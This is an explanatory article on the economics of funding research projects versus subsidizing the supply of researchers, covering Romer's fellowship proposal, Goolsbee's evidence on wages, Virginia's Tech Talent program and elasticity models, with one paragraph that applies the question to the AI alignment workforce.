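# Subsidizing the supply of researchers versus funding research projects

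## What does it mean to subsidize researchers rather than research?

Governments subsidize scientific research because whoever pays for a discovery seldom captures all of its benefits. Competitors imitate it, later inventors build on it, and customers often pay much less for it than it is worth to them. Private investors therefore do too little research on their own. A government that wants more research can subsidize either the demand for researchers or the supply. Demand-side funding pays for the research itself, which raises demand for people who can carry it out. A supply-side subsidy pays for fellowships, training or retraining to increase the number or quality of researchers.

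Governments often subsidize researchers and research at the same time. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States both raised its spending on research and development (R&D) and awarded large numbers of graduate fellowships, according to *Investing in the Best and Brightest*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington policy institute. Since the late 1990s, economists have argued that project funding partly goes to higher pay for existing researchers, and that a country short of scientists should spend more on producing them. The strength of this argument depends largely on how many more people become researchers when pay rises.

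### Who receives the money, and what for

| Instrument | Who receives the money | What the recipient has to do | What moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | A university or institute, for one investigator's project | Carry out a stated piece of research | Demand for researchers, and pay with it |
| Contract | A company, university or laboratory | Deliver work to the government's specification | Demand, and pay with it |
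| R&D tax credit | Any company with qualifying costs | Spend on R&D of its own choosing | Demand, and pay with it |
| Fellowship | A person, usually through a university | Study or do research for a set period | Number of researchers; pay falls |
| Training grant | A university or one of its departments | Train a number of students or early-career researchers | Number of researchers; pay falls |
| Retraining | Someone already qualified in another field, or the laboratory that takes them in | Learn to do research in the new field | Number of researchers in that field; pay falls |
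| Visa | Nobody: the government gives permission, not money | Take up a post or a place to study | Number of researchers in the country; pay falls |

Visas affect the supply of researchers, as fellowships do, and they act sooner, though they are not strictly a subsidy. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, notes that another country has already paid to educate an immigrant scientist, and that immigration can raise the number of skilled people very quickly, unlike many other supply-side policies.

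Whether a government funds projects or researchers, most of the money becomes somebody's income, so the conditions on it matter more than where it ends up. A project grant pays for a piece of research and lets the recipient decide whom to hire, while a fellowship goes to a person the funder has picked. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, an applicant for an individual fellowship finds a sponsor, generally their supervising scientist, and the two develop a research and training plan. Reviewers weigh the applicant's preparation and potential along with the plan, the mentors and the institution. Depending on the program, the money can cover a stipend, tuition, an allowance to the institution and childcare.

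The law behind most NIH fellowships also requires postdoctoral fellows (researchers in temporary training posts after the doctorate) to do health-related research, training or teaching afterwards in return for their funding. This requirement guards against leakage, which is subsidized trainees moving into work other than the research they trained for. Project grants need such a rule less because the funder is paying for the research itself.

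Either kind of policy can pay for things that would have happened anyway. A company may claim a tax credit for a laboratory it had already decided to build, and a fellowship may go to a student who would have finished the doctorate without it. Economists use the word additionality for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the subsidy.

### Project grants also train people

The categories in the table overlap in practice. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) describes how senior scientists in American biomedicine run the laboratories while postdocs and graduate students do most of the hands-on work. When research money grows, the senior scientists take on more postdocs and graduate students. The same grant then pays for work that produces knowledge and builds the skills of the people doing it at the same time.

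In autumn 2024, 41.5 percent of full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health in the US relied mainly on research assistantships, which are paid jobs on a professor's research. Another 15.0 percent relied mainly on fellowships and 3.5 percent on traineeships, the places that training grants pay for. These students were more than twice as likely to depend on an assistantship as on fellowships and traineeships combined, the two forms of support that exist for training. In computer and information sciences, the shares were 44.1, 12.5 and 1.5 percent. The figures come from *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students* in the *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026), a yearly census by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation.

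Federal project grants don't fund all of those assistantships. The Association of American Universities (AAU) says in *Graduate Education Funding* that assistantships on federal research grants make up the vast majority of federal support for graduate students. But federal money is the main support of only 83,962 full-time graduate students, including master's students, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*. Since 136,582 students hold research assistantships, at least 52,000 assistants get their main support elsewhere, mostly from their own universities.

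A fellowship also buys some research right away, because the fellow does research while learning. NIH pays for some retraining by supplementing a laboratory's existing research grant so that the laboratory can take in someone who wants to return to research or change fields.

A mixed case can be classified by its effect at current pay. A policy is a supply-side subsidy if it makes more people available for research at that pay, and demand-side funding if it makes employers want to hire more of them. By this test, an assistantship is demand-side funding when the student starts and a supply-side subsidy some years later, when the student enters the market with a PhD. Assistantships still differ from fellowships because laboratories decide how many assistants to hire based on their current needs, whether or not anyone will need as many PhDs later.

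### Spending is number times pay

Suppose that a field has 1,000 researchers and that a single funder pays each of them 100,000 dollars a year. Its budget is 100 million dollars. Write *E* for spending, *N* for the number of researchers and *w* for their average pay:

$$E = N \times w$$

Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001) starts from the fact that total spending on researchers, *E*, equals their number times their average pay. If a field has 1,000 researchers paid 100,000 dollars each and the funder adds 50 million dollars, the field could end up with 1,500 researchers at the old pay, the same 1,000 at 150,000 dollars each, or anything in between. An official who looks only at *E* cannot tell these outcomes apart.

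Whether extra money brings in more researchers or only raises their wages depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by one percent. If ε is zero, higher pay attracts nobody new. If ε is 2, a one percent raise brings in two percent more people. The value depends on how long one waits. A doctorate takes years, so extra money can raise wages at first and attract more talent later, as Freeman and Van Reenen expect. Van Reenen thinks supply is unlikely ever to be completely rigid, especially in a country that admits foreign scientists, though he considers it hard to expand in the short run.

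With one more assumption, that ε is the same at every level of pay, the outcome follows exactly. Let the number of people willing and able to work in the field be

$$N = A\,w^{\varepsilon}$$

where *A* measures the size of the pool: raise *A* by a tenth and there are a tenth more researchers available at any given pay. Substitute this into the spending equation, and $E = A\,w^{1+\varepsilon}$. Solving for pay, and then for numbers, gives

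$$w = \left(\frac{E}{A}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}} \qquad N = A^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}}\,E^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}}$$

If the funder multiplies its spending by *x*, pay rises by a factor of $x^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ and the number of researchers by a factor of $x^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$. The product of the two factors is *x* because spending equals pay times the number of researchers.

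A supply-side subsidy changes *A* instead. If training multiplies the pool by *a* while the budget stays put, the number of researchers rises by a factor of $a^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, and pay falls by the same factor. Here are both policies for the field of 1,000, the first with a budget 50 percent larger and the second with a pool 10 percent larger:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
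| Budget up 50 percent: pay | +50% | +31% | +14% |
| Budget up 50 percent: researchers | 0 | +14% | +31% |
| Pool up 10 percent: pay | −9.1% | −6.2% | −3.1% |
| Pool up 10 percent: researchers | +10% | +6.6% | +3.2% |

In the middle column, about 31 million of the extra 50 million dollars goes on raises for the 1,000 existing researchers, and the remaining 19 million hires about 145 newcomers at the new, higher pay. Each newcomer earns 131,000 dollars, but the funder has spent about 346,000 dollars for each one it gained, because it could not raise pay for newcomers alone. With ε at 2, the figure per newcomer falls to about 161,000 dollars. The raises transfer money from taxpayers to scientists without destroying resources, but they buy no additional research if the number of researchers stays the same.

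Training causes a different loss. When the pool grows by a tenth, 1,100 people are available at the old pay, but the unchanged budget cannot employ them all at that pay. If ε is zero, everyone accepts a 9 percent pay cut and stays. If ε is 2, pay falls by 3 percent and 68 people take other work. Some of them are new trainees, and others would have stayed had nobody trained the newcomers. This is one form of crowding out, the loss of other research or of other people's places that a subsidy causes.

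For small changes, 1/(1+ε) is both the share of a budget increase that goes into pay and the share of an increase in the pool that becomes additional researchers. With ε at 0.5, two thirds of new project money goes into pay, and the number of researchers grows by two thirds of the number of new trainees. The lower ε is, the more researchers a supply-side subsidy adds and the fewer project money adds. The effects are equal at ε = 1, where a one percent rise in either the budget or the pool adds half a percent to the number of researchers. Raising both by 10 percent gives the field 10 percent more researchers with no change in pay, whatever the elasticity, which is a fair argument for doing so, as the United States did after Sputnik. The calculation doesn't show which policy is better value, because it leaves out the cost of enlarging the pool.

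### Where the simple case breaks down

The calculation assumes one funder, but most fields have several. Suppose the government pays for a third of the 1,000 researchers and raises its spending by half, while the other funders' budgets stay the same. The field's total spending rises by about 17 percent, and with ε at 0.5, pay rises by 11 percent. The government now supports about 118 more researchers. Because pay is higher, the other funders support about 65 fewer, so the field gains about 53. Counting only the researchers the government added would therefore overstate the program's effect by a factor of more than two.

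It also assumes that researchers are all alike. If the people drawn in by higher pay or a new fellowship are much weaker than those already there, the rise in numbers overstates the rise in research. This problem applies to training as much as to grants. Van Reenen expects more researchers to mean more innovation unless the newcomers are dramatically less productive or leave for other work in large numbers. But higher pay might also keep a field's best people from leaving, a gain that wouldn't show up in a headcount.

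Finally, the calculation includes no inputs except people. Laboratories also buy equipment, materials and computing, and if suppliers can readily provide more of these, a larger budget buys more research even when ε is zero. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that most R&D spending goes on salaries, so the simple case is roughly right for research as a whole, but it could be quite inaccurate for a field that relies on expensive machines.

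Governments now face this choice in AI alignment, a small field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. They can give project grants to groups already at work, or they can pay for fellowships, mentorship and retraining to bring people in from computer science and other disciplines. A grant program that would be tiny next to the budget of biomedicine could raise a small field's spending by half in a year, as in the example above. But a small field can also recruit from much larger neighbors. If a good computer scientist can move into alignment in a few months, ε may be high, and project grants alone may attract enough researchers. If the move takes years of training, ε will be low until that training is finished. Either way, the assumption of a single funder fits alignment badly, because AI companies hire from the same pool of people and can raise their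 own offers.

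## Why did Paul Romer argue for subsidizing supply?

Romer, an economist at Stanford's business school who worked on long-run growth, came to the subject because he wanted the American economy to grow faster. Income per head in the United States had risen by about 1.8 percent a year since 1870. He estimated that raising annual growth by half a percentage point would make the economy 28 percent larger by 2050, enough to cover the cost of the baby boomers' retirement. From published estimates of the return on research, he judged that this would take additional R&D spending of one or two percent of GDP. One percent was then about 100 billion dollars a year. If it costs 200,000 dollars a year to employ and equip one research worker, spending that much would require 500,000 more of them, and Romer wanted to know where they would come from.

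Romer made his argument in a 2000 working paper, published as a book chapter in 2001. For two decades the government had tried to increase private research by subsidizing the companies that do it. The tax credit for research and experimentation and the Small Business Innovation Research grants each cost about $1 billion a year. The Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of companies' research projects, took another $300 to $400 million. All three are demand-side funding. Romer complained that few people in the debate had asked whether universities would produce more scientists in response.

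### When the number of scientists is fixed

Romer starts from the extreme case in which the elasticity of supply is zero, so higher pay doesn't increase the number of engineers. A tax credit makes it cheaper for a company to hire another engineer, but the company can only hire one away from another employer. Companies then bid against each other until the subsidy has gone into higher pay.

Economists who doubted R&D subsidies had mostly worried about additionality, or how much private research spending each subsidy dollar adds. Romer called this amount *m* and admitted that estimates of it were shaky. A dollar of tax credit seemed to add about a dollar of reported R&D, but the tax authorities were rejecting 20 to 30 percent of what companies claimed, and some of the rest may have been ordinary spending relabeled as research. One study of the small-business grants found that winners grew faster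 than similar firms, while another found that winners mostly used the grants to replace their own money. Romer's objection applies whatever the value of *m*, because even entirely new spending can go into higher wages. Goolsbee had already found signs of this in scientists' pay.

Van Reenen explains why studies of individual firms tend to miss the rise in scientists' pay that subsidies can cause. Pay rises at subsidized and unsubsidized firms alike, and the usual statistical methods remove anything that changes for all firms in the same year. A study can therefore correctly find that subsidized firms do more research than their rivals even if the country as a whole does no more than before.

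### Did American universities respond?

Romer's argument depends on how close the elasticity of the supply of scientists and engineers is to zero. Scientists and engineers in R&D grew from about 0.3 percent of the American labor force in 1950 to about 0.8 percent in the late 1960s, and Romer found no strong trend after that. Engineers as a share of all workers stopped growing at about the same time. A flat share could reflect inelastic supply, but it could also mean that employers no longer wanted more scientists. Romer thought this second explanation unlikely because technical change kept raising the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. That evidence is indirect, since it concerns skilled workers in general and not physicists or engineers.

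Van Reenen cites international figures that are less favorable to Romer's argument. They put the United States at 5.28 researchers per 1,000 employees in 1981, 7.29 in 2001 and 9.23 in 2017. These figures are evidently based on a narrower definition of a researcher than Romer's, but they show the share rising by 38 percent in the twenty years before 2001, not staying flat.

Data on degrees support Romer less than they first seem to. American universities awarded no more bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1995 than in 1981, and computer science degrees also ended the period about where they began, even though personal computers and the internet had arrived in between. But engineering degrees rose and fell within that period. SSTI, which follows state and local technology policy, reported that they peaked at more than 77,000 in the mid-1980s and then fell to 63,000, while the number in biomedical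 and chemical engineering doubled. Students were evidently responding to something, perhaps to military research spending, which climbed in the early 1980s. Someone who chose engineering in 1982 would have graduated in about 1986. A supply that responds several years late would produce a similar pattern, and Romer does not test for a delayed response.

He puts most of the blame on the colleges. A liberal arts university has a fixed number of faculty, many of them outside the sciences, and internal politics keep the relative sizes of departments stable. If more students want to study physics, the physics department can limit its teaching load by grading harshly, while departments short of students can attract them with easy grades. In data from 21 selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses earned an A or a B, against 85 percent in English, 80 percent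 in history and about 75 percent in economics and political science. Among white students, 12 percent entered college intending to major in natural science and 9 percent in engineering, but only 8 and 5 percent of graduates had majored in those fields. Minority students left these subjects at a higher rate.

These figures fit Romer's account but don't prove it, because mathematics may simply be harder to do well in than history. Some scientists, however, did see a deliberate filter. The American Institute of Physics's *Legislation To Encourage Students to Pursue S&T Careers* (2002) reports that the physicist Carl Wieman, who won the Nobel Prize in 2001, told a House subcommittee in 2002 about large introductory lecture courses designed to "weed out" students.

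Students also knew little about what a scientific career would pay. Romer had a research assistant begin applications to the top ten graduate departments in each of six scientific fields. None of the 60 departments sent information on the distribution of graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of the top ten business schools included salary information in the application packet, and an eighth said where to find it when asked. Of the top ten law schools, four included it and three more said where to find it. Students who don't know that scientists' wages have risen can hardly respond to the increase.

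Romer's best evidence compares American students with foreign ones. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates that universities awarded each year in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 to about 19,000. Doctorates awarded to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while those awarded to noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Foreign students' share of master's degrees rose from 22 percent in 1975 to 39 percent in 1995 in engineering, and from 11 to 35 percent in mathematics and computer science.

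Romer takes this as a sign that American undergraduate education was the bottleneck, since people with first degrees from elsewhere responded strongly to the same openings. That is plausible, although a place at an American graduate school also gives foreigners a way into the country, which citizens don't need. The comparison is also a problem for his model, because if foreign students fill the new places, the country's supply of researchers isn't fixed and some demand-side money does buy more research. The figures support the narrower claim that American colleges were slow to produce more American scientists.

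### Three defenses of demand-side funding

Supporters of tax credits and grants could argue that the money also buys equipment, which may be available even when scientists are scarce. Romer replies that this is a wasteful way to buy equipment. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 percent of universities' research spending in the 1990s, so a government that wanted better-equipped scientists could subsidize equipment alone for much less. His argument would be weaker in a field that spent half its budget on equipment.

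The supporter could also argue that grants move scientists to better projects, so that the country gains even if the number of scientists stays the same. Romer answers that even the strongest supporters hesitate to claim that officials choose projects better than the market does, and that a tax credit open to every firm can't improve the choice. He is right about the tax credit, but on grants he is only reporting what supporters were willing to say in 2001, and later research gives them more evidence. Howell (2017), whose study Van Reenen summarizes, compared firms that narrowly won small-business grants from the Department of Energy with firms that narrowly missed them. An early-stage grant doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and sales. Part of that gain may have come at the expense of firms that lost engineers to the winners, and comparing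 winners with losers can't show whether it did. Still, the results make it harder to dismiss the idea that grants can put scarce scientists to better use.

The most important defense of demand-side funding is that the supply of scientists responds to pay in the long run. Romer doesn't deny this outright, but he says that anyone who relies on it has to consider how colleges work and whether there are cheaper ways to get the same people. This shifts the argument from whether demand-side funding produces any new scientists to how much each one costs, which is the better question. Higher pay goes to everyone already in the field as well as to newcomers, so Romer has good reason to suspect that it is an expensive way to recruit. But he never estimates an elasticity or compares the cost per additional scientist under the two policies. His evidence shifts the burden of proof onto defenders of the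 tax credit but leaves open how much they would have to prove.

### Romer's two billion dollars

Romer wanted policymakers to separate goals from programs. Goals should be cautious and last for years, while programs should be experiments that a government drops if they fail. His main goal was to raise the share of 24-year-old Americans with a first degree in natural science or engineering from 5.4 percent to 8 percent by 2010 and 10 percent by 2020. He thought this was feasible because Britain had gone from 2.9 percent in 1975 to 8.5 percent. He also wanted new kinds of graduate training that would not harm the existing PhD system, and he wanted the government to spend about as much on supply as it already spent on subsidizing private demand, or $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year.

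About 1 billion dollars of this would go on training grants to undergraduate colleges. Reaching 8 percent would mean raising the number of science and engineering degrees from about 200,000 a year to roughly 300,000, so the grants would come to about 10,000 dollars for each additional degree. Colleges would propose their own methods, and reviewers would judge the proposals largely on the cost per additional graduate. A college that had been turning students away from science would now lose money by doing so.

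Paying colleges for each science degree would give them a reason to relabel other degrees as science or to teach science students less. Romer therefore proposed national tests of what science undergraduates had learned, modeled on the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take for college credit. The tests would measure mastery of the subject rather than rank students against each other. They would also let employers and applicants compare colleges on something other than how hard they are to get into.

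The other billion would pay for fellowships worth $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study in natural science or engineering. With about 16,700 new fellows a year, the government would support 50,000 at a time. It would offer the fellowships to promising students as they left high school, on condition that they later earned an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, so that they would know about the money while choosing their courses. Romer saw no reason to pay for their undergraduate years, because nearly all of them would get a degree of some sort anyway.

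Fellows could take the money to any university and any field of natural science or engineering. Between 1980 and 1995, the share of federally supported doctoral students on research assistantships rose from 55 to 63 percent, while the share on traineeships fell from 25 to 15 percent. A professor who pays an assistant from a grant has reason to train that person for the professor's own line of work. Romer thought this was why universities produced people suited only to academic posts, of whom some fields already had too many, while industry faced a shortage. Students who brought their own money could choose where and what to study, so universities would have a reason to design courses they wanted, in bioinformatics for example. Master's programs in engineering suggest how this might work. Departments often keep part of the tuition from these programs, and they awarded 1.7 times as many master's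 degrees in 1995 as in 1981, while the number of bachelor's degrees didn't grow.

Romer was wary of damaging academic science. Scientists will accept lower pay to keep doing research, and he suspected the apprenticeship system helps create that commitment. So his proposed fellowships would use new money and last only three years, which is shorter than a PhD.

Romer proposed a lottery to test whether the fellowships worked. The government could offer them to a random subgroup of the 100,000 or more high school students who pass the Advanced Placement calculus exam each year, and compare those students with the rest, who would get something else, perhaps a new computer. Without such a comparison, it would be easy to overrate the program. Suppose that 30 of every 100 students would have gone on to graduate study in science anyway, and that the offer raises this to 40. The government then pays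 for 40 fellowships, at 60,000 dollars each, to gain 10 students, which is 240,000 dollars for each additional student.

### From training grants to the Tech Talent bill

Romer's proposal for training grants reached Congress within the year. In October 2001 Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced the Tech Talent bill, which would have the National Science Foundation (NSF) give grants to colleges that promised to produce more science graduates. He told the Senate that Romer had "helped us think through this bill" (Congressional Record, 2001). Romer wrote in support that it would reward colleges for drawing students into science. The sponsors asked for $25 million for a first-year pilot and hoped to increase funding to about $200 million a year, a fifth of what Romer had proposed for training grants.

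Congress provided 5 million dollars for the pilot in 2002, and the budget request for the following year was 2 million, according to AIP. The House passed the bill that July, according to Washington Technology's *House passes tech talent bill* (2002). NSF's *Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Talent Expansion Program (STEP)* (2011) describes a later program with the same aim. Colleges had to set numerical targets for additional graduates and could not expand some sciences at the expense of others. NSF reviewed each project in its third year and could withhold the last two years of money. The program was close to Romer's design, but its budget was 30 million dollars a year, 3 percent of his figure. The largest universities could ask for at most 2 million dollars over five years, enough for 200 degrees at his price.

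Virginia has gone much further. In 2019, as part of its winning bid for Amazon's second headquarters, the state committed 1.1 billion dollars over 20 years to producing more computer science graduates. If a university misses its target, the state cuts its operating money in proportion to the shortfall. The University of Mary Washington, which had produced a third of its promised degrees, lost about two thirds of its award for fiscal year 2026. By 2025 the participating bachelor's programs had produced 3,924 degrees above their 2018–19 level, against a target of 1,729, according to Virginia's Tech Talent Investment Program (2025).

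It is hard to know how many of those degrees the money caused, because Virginia compares each university with its own past and has no control group. Growth that would have come anyway from students' interest in computing counts as success. Operating support to the bachelor's programs up to 2025 comes to about 30,000 dollars for each additional degree, excluding buildings and equipment. That is three times Romer's figure before adjusting for inflation. If some of the graduates would have studied computing anyway, the cost of each degree the money caused was higher.

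Virginia also ran into the relabeling problem. At first it tried to pay less for degrees that had shifted from other subjects than for degrees that came from a university's overall growth. After disputes over how to calculate this, the state dropped the distinction for 2026. By Romer's standard, a student who moves from history to computer science is a gain and one who moves from physics is not, but both add equally to the count of computer science degrees.

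### Van Reenen's restatement

Two decades after Romer, Van Reenen also argued for subsidizing supply. He added that more researchers make research cheaper, besides doing more of it themselves. When researchers are easier to hire, their pay falls, and companies can go ahead with projects they could not afford before. Demand-side funding instead raises costs for every firm that doesn't receive it. It also passes public money to people who already earn more than most, so Van Reenen thinks it could increase inequality.

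How much cheaper research adds depends on how strongly employers react to pay. Let η be the percentage by which employers want more researchers when pay falls by one percent. If training enlarges the pool of available people by one percent, the number employed rises by

$$\frac{\eta}{\eta+\varepsilon}\ \text{percent}$$

where ε is the elasticity of supply. The field of 1,000 had a fixed budget, which means an η of 1, and with ε at 0.5 it gained 6.6 percent more researchers from a pool 10 percent larger. If η is 2, because cheaper researchers persuade companies to enlarge their research budgets, the same pool gives 7.9 percent more, and total spending on researchers rises by about 4 percent without any subsidy to employers.

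Van Reenen's case still requires that the newcomers be able enough and stay in research. Lower pay makes research cheaper, but it also makes it harder to keep them there. In Italy, a change in the entry requirements for science and engineering degrees greatly increased the number of graduates. Innovation rose afterwards, especially in medicine, chemistry and information technology, but many of the graduates went into finance and similar work.

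The United States had the same leakage when it paid students directly. From 2006 to 2011, federal SMART Grants gave low-income students up to 8,000 dollars over their last two years of college if they majored in science, technology or a few other subjects. Blume-Kohout and Scott (2022), in *Incentivizing STEM participation*, compared graduates before and during the program. Among first-generation college graduates who had grant support, the share majoring in science and technology rose by about 7 percentage points. But these graduates were also less likely to work in the field afterwards, which cancelled almost all of the gain. Earlier studies of the grants found no effect on students' choice of major at public universities in Ohio, and a small rise in the number of majors but not in degrees at public universities in Texas.

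Romer's fellowships would have been somewhat less likely to go to students who then took jobs outside science, because the government would pay only once a student had started graduate training in science. SMART Grants rewarded students for their choice of major, and they received all the money before having to choose a job.

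## How much extra research money ends up as higher pay?

Romer had one direct measurement to support his warning that R&D subsidies would end up as higher pay for researchers. Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, had compared the earnings of American scientists and engineers with federal R&D spending from 1968 to 1994. The earnings data came from the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate.

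*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* reported that pay rose significantly when federal spending rose, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often work on defense. Mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because a strong economy would probably have raised pay for every kind of engineer, but the raises went mainly to the occupations the Pentagon needed.

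Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If an evaluation credits a program with 150 dollars of additional research, and this is 50 percent too high, the program bought 100 dollars of research. The other 50 dollars, a third of the total, went to higher pay for the same work. If the estimate is 30 percent too high, the share that went to higher pay is a little under a quarter. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went to higher salaries, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

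Companies with no federal money also paid for the raises. When the government bids up the pay of electrical engineers, computer manufacturers have to match it and can afford less research of their own. In 1999 TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, nevertheless wanted Washington to double its spending on basic research. The year before, it had successfully lobbied for more immigrant visas because its members couldn't find enough skilled workers. If Goolsbee was right, the new spending would have made such workers more expensive.

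Goolsbee's method can't measure long-run effects. A student who chooses physics because physicists are well paid may take ten years to finish a doctorate, and by then the federal budget may have fallen again. The new physicist would then affect pay in a year when spending is low, so it would be hard to trace the effect back to the earlier boom. The 27 years of data also contain only 27 values of the federal budget, however many engineers answered the survey. He accepted that subsidies can eventually draw more people into science, but he thought raising everyone's salary was a roundabout way to do it.

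### Private spending can rise while private research shrinks

Economists who defend demand-side funding often point out that public research money seems to attract private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied this effect. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may fund industries whose companies were about to do more research anyway. The paper therefore used changes in defense R&D, which depend more on wars and threats than on an industry's prospects. Many rich countries, for example, raised defense R&D sharply after 2001. When public R&D rose by 10 percent, private R&D rose by 4.3 percent, according to ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute in Washington. In a country where companies spend twice as much on R&D as the government does, each extra public dollar would bring 86 cents of extra private money.

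This looks like the opposite of crowding out, but spending is number times pay, and companies could be spending more because each researcher costs more. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, worked out when this happens. Suppose the total number of researchers, *L*, is fixed. Companies employ *L<sub>P</sub>* of them, and the government's budget *G* pays for the other *L<sub>G</sub>* at the same pay, *w*:

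$$L = L_P + L_G \qquad G = w\,L_G \qquad w = f(L_P)$$

The function *f* gives the value to companies of the last researcher they employ, which is higher when they employ fewer. If the government's budget grows, it hires researchers away from companies. The companies drop their least valuable projects, and pay rises until it matches the value of the projects that remain. The number of private researchers therefore always falls. Whether companies end up spending more or less depends on η, the measure of how strongly employers react to pay. Written in terms of η, David and Hall's result is that a one percent rise in *G* changes private spending by

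$$\frac{1-\eta}{1+\eta\,L_P/L_G}\ \text{percent}$$

When the government spends more on research, private spending also rises if η is below 1. In a field of 1,000 researchers where the government pays for a third and η is 0.3, a 10 percent increase in the government's budget raises pay by 6.2 percent and moves twelve researchers from companies to government projects. Companies then spend 4.3 percent more, the same increase that Moretti and colleagues found, although they employ fewer people and the field has gained no researchers.

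David and Hall expected public and private research spending to rise together in countries where companies do most of the research, and to move in opposite directions where the government does most of it. If they were right, studies of different countries should disagree, which would help explain why David, Hall and Toole (1999) found the results "ambivalent" overall when they reviewed 35 years of estimates in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*

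So the 4.3 percent figure is not enough to refute Goolsbee. Moretti and colleagues' data on staff and pay are more useful. They cover industries in the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, and individual French firms. An abstract of an early version of the paper, reprinted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, describes the rise in private spending as an actual increase in R&D employment and not just higher labor costs, whereas private employment fell in the example above. If this result is right, the industries that received public money gained researchers, so the workforce within each industry was not fixed.

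### Where did the extra researchers come from?

One industry can gain researchers by drawing them from another. Suppose companies A and B each spend $50 million on 500 researchers, at $100,000 per researcher. The government gives A another $20 million for research, and nobody new enters the field. The two companies now have $120 million to spend on the same 1,000 people, so pay rises to $120,000. A can then afford 583 researchers and B only 417.

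The subsidy raised everyone's pay by 20 percent and did not increase the total number of researchers. But an economist comparing the two companies would see that A has a 40 percent larger budget than B, 40 percent more researchers, and the same pay, and would naturally conclude that the subsidy added researchers without raising pay. This is why, as Van Reenen warned, studies of individual firms can miss a general rise in pay.

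Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* estimates the effect of the tax credits that American states offer on R&D, using data from 1981 to 2004. A one percent fall in the cost of R&D in a state eventually raised R&D there by about 2.5 percent, but nearly all of the increase was R&D that would otherwise have taken place in other states. The country as a whole gained very little, so the state-level estimate greatly overstates the national effect.

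Comparisons between industries should mislead less than comparisons between states, because a laboratory can move across a state line more easily than a chemist can become an aeronautical engineer. They can still mislead, because software engineers, statisticians and physicists work in many industries. Comparisons between biomedical fields may have the same problem. Azoulay and colleagues (2019), cited in Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), found that NIH spending leads private companies to take out more patents. The additional patents are good evidence that the research was useful, but a field with more NIH money may get some of them by hiring people away from a field with less. A comparison of the two fields would then count the second field's loss as part of the first field's gain.

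### The national total, ten years later

Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid this problem by studying the whole American economy, because the national total doesn't change when an engineer moves from one employer to another. They examined budget decisions since the Second World War that funded R&D at five federal agencies, including NASA, NIH and the Department of Defense. They used the history of each large funding change to exclude any that Congress might have made because of the state of the economy or of technology, then tracked productivity for 15 years after each remaining change.

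Extra money for nondefense research had little visible effect at first, but business-sector productivity was higher 8 to 15 years later. A one percent increase in the country's stock of government-funded R&D eventually raised that productivity by about 0.2 percent. Patents, science and engineering doctorates, and the number of people working in R&D also rose. There would have been no reason for these increases if the money had gone only into raises for existing researchers. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that nondefense R&D earns a return of 140 to 210 percent. Cutting the lower figure by a third, the most that Goolsbee's correction would require, still leaves a return above 90 percent.

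This is the best evidence that demand-side funding increases the amount of research done in the long run, but it is less clear that it does so by raising researchers' pay. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that increases in nondefense funding lead to especially persistent growth in research at universities and government agencies. University research grants pay for assistantships, so they can produce more PhDs even if salaries never change. The growth in doctorates may owe more to this training than to students responding to higher pay for scientists.

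Defense research differs in that most of the extra money went to development and product improvement, and businesses did more of the work. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that it produced lasting productivity gains within 15 years. Private R&D rose after a defense increase, but the gain later reversed. That could reconcile their results with those of Moretti and colleagues, if the 4.3 percent describes the early years. This pattern also fits Goolsbee's finding that raises were largest in defense occupations. But secrecy could also explain why military research does little for other industries, and Fieldhouse and Mertens allow that its benefits may take more than 15 years to appear.

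A boom in public research spending can also help private research after the boom ends. David and Hall describe how large programs such as Apollo and the "Star Wars" missile defense project made scientists' salaries rise too far and then fall back. When the government stops hiring, people who trained during the boom take their skills to companies, often for less than they had hoped to earn, and add to private research for many years. An economist who looks only at the years after the boom will see public spending fall while private research grows, and may wrongly conclude that the public program had been holding private research back.

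### The newcomers may be less able

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, while the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. These figures suggest that the total ability of researchers, relative to the size of the workforce, grew by only about half.

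They inferred ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the people closest to leaving were weaker than the average researcher. If so, drawing in more people will lower average ability. They attribute most of the decline in average ability to the expansion of college education, not to research funding. The share of college graduates who become researchers has fallen, which slightly raised the average.

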